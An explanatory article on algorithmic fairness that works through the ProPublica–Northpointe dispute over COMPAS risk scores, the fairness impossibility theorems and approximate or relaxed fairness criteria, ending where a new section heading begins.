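# Algorithmic fairness: the turn from formal metrics to sociotechnical critique, and its bearing on AI alignment

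## The COMPAS dispute and the mathematical definitions of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer-assisted decisions treat different people and groups, and how to make that treatment just. These decisions include who gets a loan, a job interview or release from jail before trial. From about 2012, computer scientists wrote mathematical definitions of fairness and built systems to meet them. Within a few years, some of the same researchers, along with lawyers and sociologists, were arguing that fairness is a property of courts, employers and other institutions, and that no formula applied to software can capture it. The disagreement bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the relevant people intend or value, because parts of that field also rely on formal definitions and theorems about them.

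A dispute over a score used in American courts brought several of the competing definitions of fairness into the open. It began in May 2016, when the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation into COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, now Equivant, sold COMPAS to courts and prisons as a way to estimate who would commit further crimes. The software uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, to produce scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High. Race is not among the questions, and Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret.

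Broward County, Florida, adopted the COMPAS software in 2008, when the sheriff's office was looking for an alternative to building another jail. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after arrest, and judges saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial.

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to the article, explains the rest of the method. The reporters matched names and birth dates to county criminal records running to April 2016, and found errors in about 4 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a person as a recidivist after a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated Medium and High scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe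 wrote in its user guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in Low ones.

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had labelled 28 per cent of Black defendants as low-risk, compared with 48 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

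Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that ProPublica had asked the wrong question. In its view, a judge who sees a label wants to know how often people with that label reoffend, and whether the answer depends on race. COMPAS did well on that test. In ProPublica's own analysis, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a higher-risk label had a new arrest. The continuing debate, as Raghavan (2024) writes in *What Should We Do When Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, centred "not on the facts or the data" but on how to measure bias.

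### The two-by-two table

Both sides' figures come from the same table, which sorts defendants by the label they received and what happened afterwards. These are ProPublica's counts for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two years of follow-up.

| | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
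| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

A higher-risk label with no later arrest is a false positive (FP), and a low-risk label with a later arrest is a false negative (FN). ProPublica's article opened with one of each. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8 and had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old shoplifter with earlier convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 and later went to prison for a warehouse burglary. The correct labels are true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN). Five quantities follow, and they do most of the work in this literature:

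- The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, whatever the label: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN). It was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.
- The false positive rate is the share labelled higher risk among people without the outcome: FP / (FP + TN), or 45 and 23 per cent.
- The false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among people with the outcome: FN / (FN + TP), or 28 and 48 per cent.
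- The positive predictive value is the share with the outcome among people labelled higher risk: TP / (TP + FP), or 63 and 59 per cent.
- The share labelled higher risk is (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), or 59 and 35 per cent.

Each group definition of fairness requires one or more of these quantities to be equal across groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) writes them as conditional probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, Y = 1 means a new arrest, Ŷ = 1 means a higher-risk label, b and w stand for the two groups, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

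Northpointe's standard was predictive parity, which holds when people labelled higher risk go on to have the outcome at the same rate in each group: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, b) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, w).

Error rate balance holds when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, b) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, w), and P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, b) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, w). ProPublica used this standard. Many papers call it equalised odds, and use "equality of opportunity" for a weaker version that applies only to people with Y = 1.

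Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when the same share of each group gets the label, regardless of outcomes: P(Ŷ = 1 | b) = P(Ŷ = 1 | w). COMPAS was far from satisfying it, but neither side emphasized this. Chouldechova considers the criterion suited to hiring or admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Predictive parity reads down a column of the table and error rate balance reads along a row. A judge knows the label and has to guess the outcome, so the column is the natural place for a judge to look. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the row, because it gives the chance that someone like him gets the wrong label. Neither reading is a mistake. On the same data Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off of 4 or above and violated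 error rate balance at every cut-off she tried. (The gap between 63 and 59 per cent is at the edge of what chance alone would produce in groups of this size.)

Part of the dispute was about method, and ProPublica's methods held up only in part. Northpointe objected that combining the Medium and High risk categories had exaggerated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that the racial gap grew when only High scores were counted, with Black defendants who had no new arrest three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled High. This answers the objection with respect to the gap.

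ProPublica also cited a regression in which Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Northpointe called the model misspecified. The regression is a more elaborate version of the error rate comparison, because it also compares the scores of defendants with the same later outcome. Someone who rejects error rate balance as the standard therefore has no reason to accept it.

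ProPublica misinterpreted its likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica inferred that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. In its own table, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants with higher scores. The inference fails because a likelihood ratio measures how far a higher score should shift the estimated chance of reoffending from the base rate, and the base rate was higher for Black defendants.

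The data also have a flaw. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many recidivists in its two-year file. With a consistent cut-off on the screening date, the overall recidivism rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The extra recidivists inflate the "new arrest" rows of the table, which distorts the base rates and positive predictive values because these combine rows. They barely affect the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica calculated within a row, so the central finding about errors still holds. The figures of 51 and 39 per cent describe ProPublica's file and should not be taken for the true rates in Broward County.

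### Scores instead of labels

A label discards information, since scores of 5 and 10 both count as higher risk. The usual criterion for the score itself is calibration within groups, which requires that, in every group, the outcome occurs at the predicted rate among people given the same score. If the score S is expressed as a probability, this means P(Y = 1 | S = s, g) = s for every score s and every group g. In Raghavan's example, a predicted risk of 15 per cent must correspond to an actual rate of 15 per cent in every group, not 17 per cent for white defendants and 13 per cent for Black defendants.

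COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so Chouldechova uses a weaker condition, that a given score should correspond to the same rearrest rate in both groups. She finds that COMPAS approximately meets this condition, though some gaps remain. By ProPublica's counts, 35 per cent of Black defendants labelled low risk were rearrested, compared with 29 per cent of white defendants with that label. If anything, the labels understated the measured risk of Black defendants. How much this matters depends on whether rearrest is a sound measure of crime.

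A score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose a score of 5 means a 50 per cent chance of rearrest in both groups and a score of 9 means 80 per cent. If everyone above the cut-off in one group has a 5, while half of those above it in the other group have a 5 and half have a 9, the positive predictive values are 50 and 65 per cent. A similar difference in the distribution of scores probably contributed to the gap between 59 and 63 per cent, because white defendants' scores clustered at the low end of the scale and Black defendants' scores were spread evenly.

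Error rate balance has a counterpart for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define balance for the negative class to mean that people without the outcome have the same average score in each group: E[S | Y = 0, b] = E[S | Y = 0, w], where E is the average. Balance for the positive class is the same condition for people with the outcome: E[S | Y = 1, b] = E[S | Y = 1, w].

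The argument for calibration is that without it, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. The argument for balance is that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores than such people in the other group. Both arguments are good, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ, no prediction method can satisfy both demands except in special cases. Chouldechova proved a parallel result for labels.

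### Individual and counterfactual fairness

The group criteria are appealing largely because anyone with a list of labels, outcomes and group memberships can check them. They are also limited, because they constrain only totals and averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues had already made this objection to statistical parity in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). A firm could satisfy statistical parity by offering its product to the right proportion of a minority while deliberately choosing the members least suited to it.

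Dwork and colleagues propose an alternative, individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. A classifier M assigns each person x a probability for each possible decision, and must satisfy D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people. Here d(x, y) is how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 (alike) to 1, and D is how different their probabilities are. If two defendants are 0.1 apart, their chances of release may differ by at most ten percentage points. A classifier that gives everyone the same probabilities always meets this condition, so the decision-maker looks for the most useful classifier that meets it. Dwork and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds it efficiently.

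Individual fairness, unlike the group measures, requires the distance d. Someone has to specify how alike two defendants are as bail risks, or two applicants as borrowers, before the condition can be applied. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply the metric and keep it open to public revision, but they call justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. This is a large gap, since most disagreements about discrimination are about which differences between people ought to count.

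Counterfactual fairness asks about one person in two worlds. In the definition of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for a person with features x and group a, and any other group a′:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

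The arrow means "with group membership A set to this value", and U stands for unobserved background facts about the person. The analyst infers the likely background facts from the person's actual record, changes the person's group, and works out everything that would have changed as a result, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show that a model can treat a racial group unfairly without using race. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will therefore overcharge members of that race. Adding race to a simple linear model removes the overcharge, because the model can then separate the preference for red linked to aggression from the preference linked to race. The absence of race from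 Northpointe's questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that its scores are fair. Tim Brennan, a Northpointe founder, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness.

Counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model, which is a diagram of which facts about a person cause which others, with an equation for each. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying those equations is a strong assumption. Two analysts with the same data but different diagrams can reach opposite conclusions about whether a prediction is fair, and they can't use a two-by-two table of predictions and outcomes to settle which diagram is right.

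### Sociotechnical systems

All of these definitions apply to a score, a label or a rule for making decisions. A sociotechnical system is broader and includes both a technology and the people, rules and institutions that determine what it does in practice. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf (2024) trace the term to researchers at the Tavistock Institute in Britain, who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. New machinery should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns offset the gains. The miners had organised their working lives around small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug, and the machines had broken up those teams. The researchers concluded that the owner could not fix the problems with the machinery and the workforce separately.

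In Broward County, the system included the score, the judge, the recommended bond and the defendant's ability to pay it. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the county's pretrial release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. The false positive rates of 45 and 23 per cent therefore measure how defendants were labelled, not how many people of either race stayed in jail because of a score.

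In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) applied the concept to fairness research itself. They presented the paper at what is now the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT). The conference grew out of machine-learning workshops, first met in New York in February 2018, and brings computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists. The ninth meeting, in Montréal in 2026, drew a record 985 full paper submissions, up from 812, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026).

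## What the impossibility theorems prove

Northpointe could not have ended the COMPAS dispute by building a version that met both its own standard and ProPublica's, unless that version made no mistakes. In 2016, Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues proved impossibility theorems, which require only school algebra and show that a set of conditions, each desirable alone, cannot all hold except in special cases.

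### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's result comes from counting the people in a two-by-two table. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the label misses, so the number of true positives is

TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes how many false positives come with them:

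FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

If the PPV is 60 per cent, for instance, there are two false positives for every three true ones. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates will differ whenever their base rates do.

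Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| True positives (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

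A high-risk label is correct equally often in both groups, the same share of people with the outcome get the label in each, and the number of people labeled high-risk in each group exactly matches the number who have the outcome. Yet a person without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in one group as in the other. The group with the higher base rate has more true positives, and therefore more false positives, but fewer people without the outcome, so a larger share of them are wrongly labeled.

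In Broward County, by ProPublica's counts, the odds of a new arrest were 1,901 to 1,795 among Black defendants, or 1.06, and 966 to 1,488 among white defendants, or 0.65. Putting these into the identity reproduces the published false positive rates:

- Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45
- White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23

Base rates explain only part of this gap. The odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, and the share of rearrested defendants whom COMPAS had flagged was also 1.38 times as large. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduced the gap, contributing a factor of 0.85. The product of these three factors is 1.91, the ratio of the two false positive rates. So some imbalance was unavoidable once the predictive values were equal, but the identity did not require one this large.

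Chouldechova lists three ways to redistribute the imbalance. The table shows the result of each, calculated from ProPublica's counts with the figures for white defendants held fixed. Each cell gives the figure for Black defendants first, then the one for white defendants.

| | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS as used | 63% / 59% | 28% / 48% | 45% / 23% |
| Equal PPV and FPR | 59% / 59% | 68% / 48% | 23% / 23% |
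| Equal PPV and FNR | 59% / 59% | 48% / 48% | 38% / 23% |
| Equal FPR and FNR | 70% / 59% | 48% / 48% | 23% / 23% |

These combinations are arithmetically possible, but whether a given score can reach them depends on how well it separates people who will have a new arrest from those who won't. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would make the label miss 68 per cent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. A higher-risk label would then mean a 70 per cent chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and 59 per cent for a white one.

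Chouldechova also calculates how unequal error rates could affect defendants' penalties. Suppose a court gives everyone with a high-risk label the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people with no new arrest, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If penalties range from zero to 12 months, the gap in the Broward data means that Black defendants with no new arrest would receive about two and a half extra months on average. Longer criminal records do not fully account for the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, she found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

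These base rates come from ProPublica's flawed two-year file. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* corrects them to 43 per cent for Black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants. The gap is about as wide as before, so the conflict remains. The corrected predictive values are 55 and 49 per cent, which somewhat weakens the case that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity.

### The theorem for scores

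Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict also arises for scores with many levels. Their theorem concerns calibration within groups and the two balance conditions, which require that people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups. A score can satisfy all three only if perfect prediction is possible or the two groups have the same base rate.

The set-up assumes favorable conditions for the predictor. Each person has a list of features, which may include group membership. The predictor is given the exact share of people with each list who have the outcome, so more data would not help. It can use any number of score levels and can randomly split people with identical features between levels.

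The proof starts from calibration, which means that if 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them have the outcome. The 100 scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that the average score equals the base rate, p.

Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. People without the outcome make up a share 1 − p of the group, so

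(1 − p)x + py = p.

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Rearranging the equation gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If the base rates differ, the odds p/(1 − p) differ too. x cannot equal two different multiples of 1 − y unless 1 − y is zero, so y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone with the outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

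People with the outcome fall short of a score of 1 by an average of 1 − y. If the score is calibrated, the scores of people without the outcome must add up to the total shortfall. Suppose y is 0.7. At a base rate of 50 per cent, there is one person without the outcome for each person with it, so people without it average 0.3. At a base rate of 30 per cent, there are seven people without the outcome for every three with it, so a shortfall of 0.9 is divided among seven people, who average about 0.13.

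Equal base rates is the less demanding of the two exceptions, but it guarantees little. The predictor can always satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the common base rate as a score, but that score doesn't distinguish between people. The most accurate possible score may still be unbalanced, in which case any score that meets the conditions is less accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that when people with identical features must get identical scores, even deciding whether an informative fair score exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

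Predictions in criminal justice are far from perfect. Raghavan cites Northpointe's own analysis, which found that COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.7. This means that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, COMPAS gives the reoffender the higher risk score about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

There is a further exception for labels. An imperfect label can satisfy both predictive parity and error rate balance if it never produces a false positive and misses the same share of people with the outcome in each group. Its PPV is then 100 per cent and its FPR is zero in every group. The exception disappears if people labelled low risk must also be equally likely to have the outcome in both groups. Suppose the label in the example of two groups of 1,000 identified 60 per cent of people with the outcome and made no false positives. Of the people labelled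 low risk, 200 out of 700 would have the outcome in one group (29 per cent) and 120 out of 820 in the other (15 per cent).

Statistical parity also conflicts with the other criteria when base rates differ. Calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score. Balanced scores can have the same average in both groups only if people with the outcome score the same on average as people without it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a related result about the features used for prediction. When base rates differ, removing all group information from the features, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes everything that could predict the outcome.

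Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, adds a criterion that neither ProPublica nor Northpointe emphasised, the ratio of positive predictions to actual outcomes. In Broward County there were 114 higher-risk labels for every 100 Black defendants with a new arrest, and 88 for every 100 such white defendants. Miconi proves that when a label is imperfect and base rates differ, equalising this ratio, both error rates or both predictive values across groups makes the other two criteria unequal. A pair of rates or values counts as unequal if either member differs, so a label can still equalise Miconi's ratio, the PPV and the FNR together, as the label in the worked example does. The false positive rate and the negative predictive value then differ between groups.

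### Approximate fairness and better prediction

Courts and lenders do not need exact equality, so a theorem about exact equality might seem to have little practical importance. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version. Suppose the three conditions hold to within a small proportion ε. Then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

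f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

At a tolerance of 1 per cent, f(ε) is about 0.105. The gap of 12 percentage points in ProPublica's base rates exceeds this, so only a nearly perfect score could have met all three conditions within that tolerance. At a tolerance of 5 per cent, f(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem excludes nothing in Broward County. The theorem is therefore much more restrictive at tolerances near zero than at those a regulator might accept. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) is consistent with this, since it finds many feasible models when metrics may differ by up to 5 per cent between groups and base rates differ by less than 20 points.

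Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the bound with an equation. For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole, though not necessarily in each group,

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

Imbalance is a weighted sum of two gaps between the groups' average scores, one among people with the outcome and one among people without it. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups' actual outcome rates at each score. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The last factor is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it, and it is zero when base rates are equal. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows because, if imbalance and miscalibration are both zero,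 one of the factors on the right must be zero, so either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal.

The equation also works for labels if each label is treated as a score equal to the overall rate of new arrests among the people who received it. In ProPublica's counts, the mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants make up 66.3 per cent of the people with a new arrest and 54.7 per cent of the people without one, so the total to divide between unequal error rates and miscalibration is 0.026. Unequal error rates account for about 56 per cent of this total. Miscalibration, meaning that the same label corresponded to different rates of new arrests by race, accounts for the other 44 per cent. By this measure, COMPAS was further from Northpointe's ideal than the predictive values of 63 and 59 per cent suggest. Most of the miscalibration comes from the low-risk label, because Black defendants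 who received it were more often arrested again.

A more accurate model shrinks the total, so better prediction eases the conflict, while an intervention that makes a model less accurate enlarges the total. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments with COMPAS data, methods from two fairness toolkits that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew. But unfairness to one group at one point can cancel unfairness to the other group elsewhere, so a small total does not prove that a model is fair to either group.

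Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict depends on the outcome being a yes or a no. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and every share from nothing to the whole is equally common. The lender can tell only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts 75 per cent for those who will and 25 per cent for the rest. Suppose also that one group makes up 90 per cent of the better payers and 10 per cent of the worse ones, and that within each half, group membership is unrelated to the share repaid. The predictions are then calibrated in both groups, and borrowers who repay the same share get the same prediction, even though one group repays 70 per cent on average and the other 30 per cent, and the predictions are far from perfect. The example is contrived, and Elzayn and Goldin give conditions under which the impossibility returns, but it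 shows that the theorem does not cover every kind of prediction.

### What follows and what does not

All of the proofs apply to human decisions as well as to algorithms. A judge who chooses which defendants to release and which to detain produces a two-by-two table, and Chouldechova's identity holds for that table as it does for COMPAS's. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of who carries it, whether made by a computer or a doctor, must have at least one of three faults: it is systematically too high or too low for one sex, it gives healthy people of one sex higher average scores, or it gives carriers of one sex higher average scores. Miconi concludes that a critic can portray any imperfect predictor as biased by choosing the right measure.

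The theorems are therefore a poor argument for replacing risk scores with unaided judgement. Raghavan describes a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that drew on them to oppose actuarial risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system. But a judge who estimates without software which defendants will return to court faces the same conflict between fairness criteria. The brief's conclusion needs a premise that the theorems don't supply, such as the theory of punishment Raghavan attributes to Harcourt, in which punishment should depend on what people have done and not on what they are likely to do. That theory may be a good reason to stop forecasting. If a court did stop, the arithmetic would still apply to its decisions, but there would be less reason to treat predictive parity or error rates as tests of fairness.

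Chouldechova opposes abandoning data-driven tools and cites a large literature in which they tend to be more accurate than professionals' judgements. This evidence is also separate from the theorems, which don't establish whether anyone should make predictions at all.

The theorems also take base rates as given. In Broward County the base rate is the rate of recorded arrests, which may differ from the rate of offending, and the theorems apply to whatever outcome the analyst records. People may also change their behaviour in response to how an institution classifies them, a possibility that Penn and Patty (2026) model in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. In their scheme, the institution first equalises the error rates by adding randomness to its decisions. It then sets the stakes, such as the size of a fine, separately for each group so that both comply at the same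 rate. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the two groups have identical tables, so predictive parity holds as well.

The drawback is that, under this scheme, the same decision can carry a heavier penalty for members of one group. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, which many people accept. A fine that depended on race would be much harder to defend, so the scheme is more promising for tax or benefit rules than for criminal sentences. It also assumes that people know the stakes and respond to them. Penn and Patty establish that the conflict depends on base rates staying unequal, and institutions can sometimes affect whether they do.

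The theorems rule out certain combinations of group criteria, but they do not show that fairness is impossible. Each criterion is achievable alone, sometimes too easily. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, notes that an assessor who gives everyone the base rate of their group satisfies calibration perfectly. An innocent person from a group with a high base rate would get a high score purely because of the group, and would have good grounds to complain. Stewart also shows that removing a form of bias between groups defined one way, such as by race, can make it impossible to remove the same form of bias between groups defined another way, such as by sex.

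The theorems do not cover individual fairness, counterfactual fairness, or whether a court should detain people before trial. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, object that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The objection is sound against the slogan that fairness is impossible, but Kleinberg and colleagues claimed only that certain trade-offs are unavoidable.

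A vendor or a court could also misuse the theorems by dismissing any particular disparity as a mathematical necessity, on the grounds that every imperfect predictor violates some criterion. Miconi warns against using the incompatibility "as a cover for obvious injustices". In the Broward data, unequal base rates made some disparity inevitable, but not all of it. If COMPAS had given Black defendants the same PPV and FNR as white defendants, their false positive rate would have been 38 per cent instead of 45. The difference reflects how this particular score and cut-off worked.

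The theorems give no reason to prefer one criterion to another. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict. Penn and Patty liken choosing between criteria to asking a statistician whether a false positive is worse than a false negative. The statistician would need to know who bears each error and how much harm it does, which the two-by-two table of predictions and outcomes doesn't show.

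## Replies that keep the formal approach

Many researchers accepted the impossibility theorems and kept looking for a mathematical standard of fairness. Some settled for approximate equality between groups, or for criteria that hold at different stages of a decision. Others argued that fairness never required all the criteria. Still others replaced averages over two large groups with conditions that cover many smaller groups.

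### Relaxing the conditions

Bell and colleagues, in *The Possibility of Fairness*, worked out how much room a small tolerance for differences between groups leaves. They begin with accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, in place of positive predictive value (PPV). Suppose the base rates of two groups differ by d, and their accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates may each differ by up to t. As long as t is no more than half of d, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that remains possible is

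4t/d − 4t²/d².

If d is 20 points and t is 5 points, the share is 75 per cent. It is this large because a group's overall error rate is an average of its false positive and false negative rates, weighted by its base rate. When the two rates are close, the weights hardly matter, so groups with different base rates have similar accuracy. But equal accuracy is easier to achieve than predictive parity, because a label can equalise accuracy exactly, whatever the base rates, if its false positive rate equals its false negative rate.

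Bell and colleagues found no such formula for PPV, so they counted the feasible combinations by computer on a grid with steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points.

In Broward County, a tolerance of five points would have made it arithmetically possible to satisfy all three measures at once. For Black defendants, the label could have had a PPV of 64 per cent, a false negative rate of 53 per cent and a false positive rate of 28 per cent, each within five points of the figure for white defendants. But it would have missed nearly twice as many of the Black defendants who had a new arrest as COMPAS did. Black defendants with no new arrest would still have received the label more often than white defendants with no new arrest.

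Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and an American census survey. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, they looked for a selection of people that met all three conditions within a small margin without lowering the PPV. They found one in 29 cases. Solutions were harder to find when base rates were low and the gap between them was large. There was none for a German exam with base rates of 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones, but there were solutions for commuting times in New York, where the base rates of racial groups were closer to 50 per cent, although they differed by more than 20 points.

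These experiments show that a fair selection existed among the applicants, but the computer found it using outcomes that were already known. A lender does not know in advance who will default, and a model given only the applicants' features may be unable to find such a selection. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this problem open.

Another compromise requires the score to be calibrated and the final decision to have balanced error rates. Raghavan describes such a design by Reich and Vijaykumar, in which a person applies a cut-off to a calibrated score. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) also constructs an example. Here is a simple one, with two groups of 1,000 people and a court that detains everyone with a score above 50 per cent.

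| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People above the cut-off | 400 | 320 |
| Of these, people with the outcome | 300 | 180 |
| Score of everyone above the cut-off | 75% | 56% |
| People below the cut-off | 600 | 680 |
| Of these, people with the outcome | 200 | 120 |
| Score of everyone below the cut-off | 33% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |

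The scores are calibrated in both groups and the decisions have equal error rates. Predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's identity implies it must. Among detained people, 75 per cent have the outcome in one group and 56 per cent in the other. The design works only if the judge keeps to the cut-off. A judge who detained only people with scores above 60 per cent would release everyone in the group with the lower base rate and no additional people in the other.

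Software can also leave some cases to a human judge. Suppose that 500 people in the group with the 30 per cent base rate are plainly low-risk, and 50 of them have the outcome. If the judge decides those cases, the software decides the group's other 500, of whom 250 have the outcome. Their base rate is 50 per cent, the same as the other group's, so the software can satisfy every criterion on the cases it decides. Raghavan points out that the theorems still apply to the whole process, including the judge. In this example, everyone the judge sees comes from one group.

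Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that when base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score can satisfy one of the two balance conditions, or one weighted combination of them, but no more. To satisfy the condition for people without the outcome, the designer takes the group in which such people have the lower average score and replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of a group has the outcome at the group's base rate. They also become less informative, and the average score of the group's members without the outcome rises until it matches the other group's.

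Equalizing the average score of people without the outcome across two groups can remove all the information from one group's scores. In the example that illustrated the theorem for scores, that average was 0.3 in one group and 0.13 in the other, which had a base rate of 30 per cent. To raise 0.13 to 0.3, the designer has to give every member of the lower-risk group the same score of 0.3, and predictions for the other group do not improve.

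Even this would have failed with COMPAS. Black defendants who did not reoffend had an average score above the white base rate, so a gap would have remained even if every white defendant's score had been replaced with that base rate. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that the method is unfair to individuals, because it chooses who loses their score at random rather than by how uncertain their case is. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method makes fewer errors unless the predictions for the worse-served group improve. They suggest that designers may do better to choose between calibration and equal error rates, and that the most useful change to COMPAS would be to predict more accurately for Black defendants.

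### Rejecting some of the criteria

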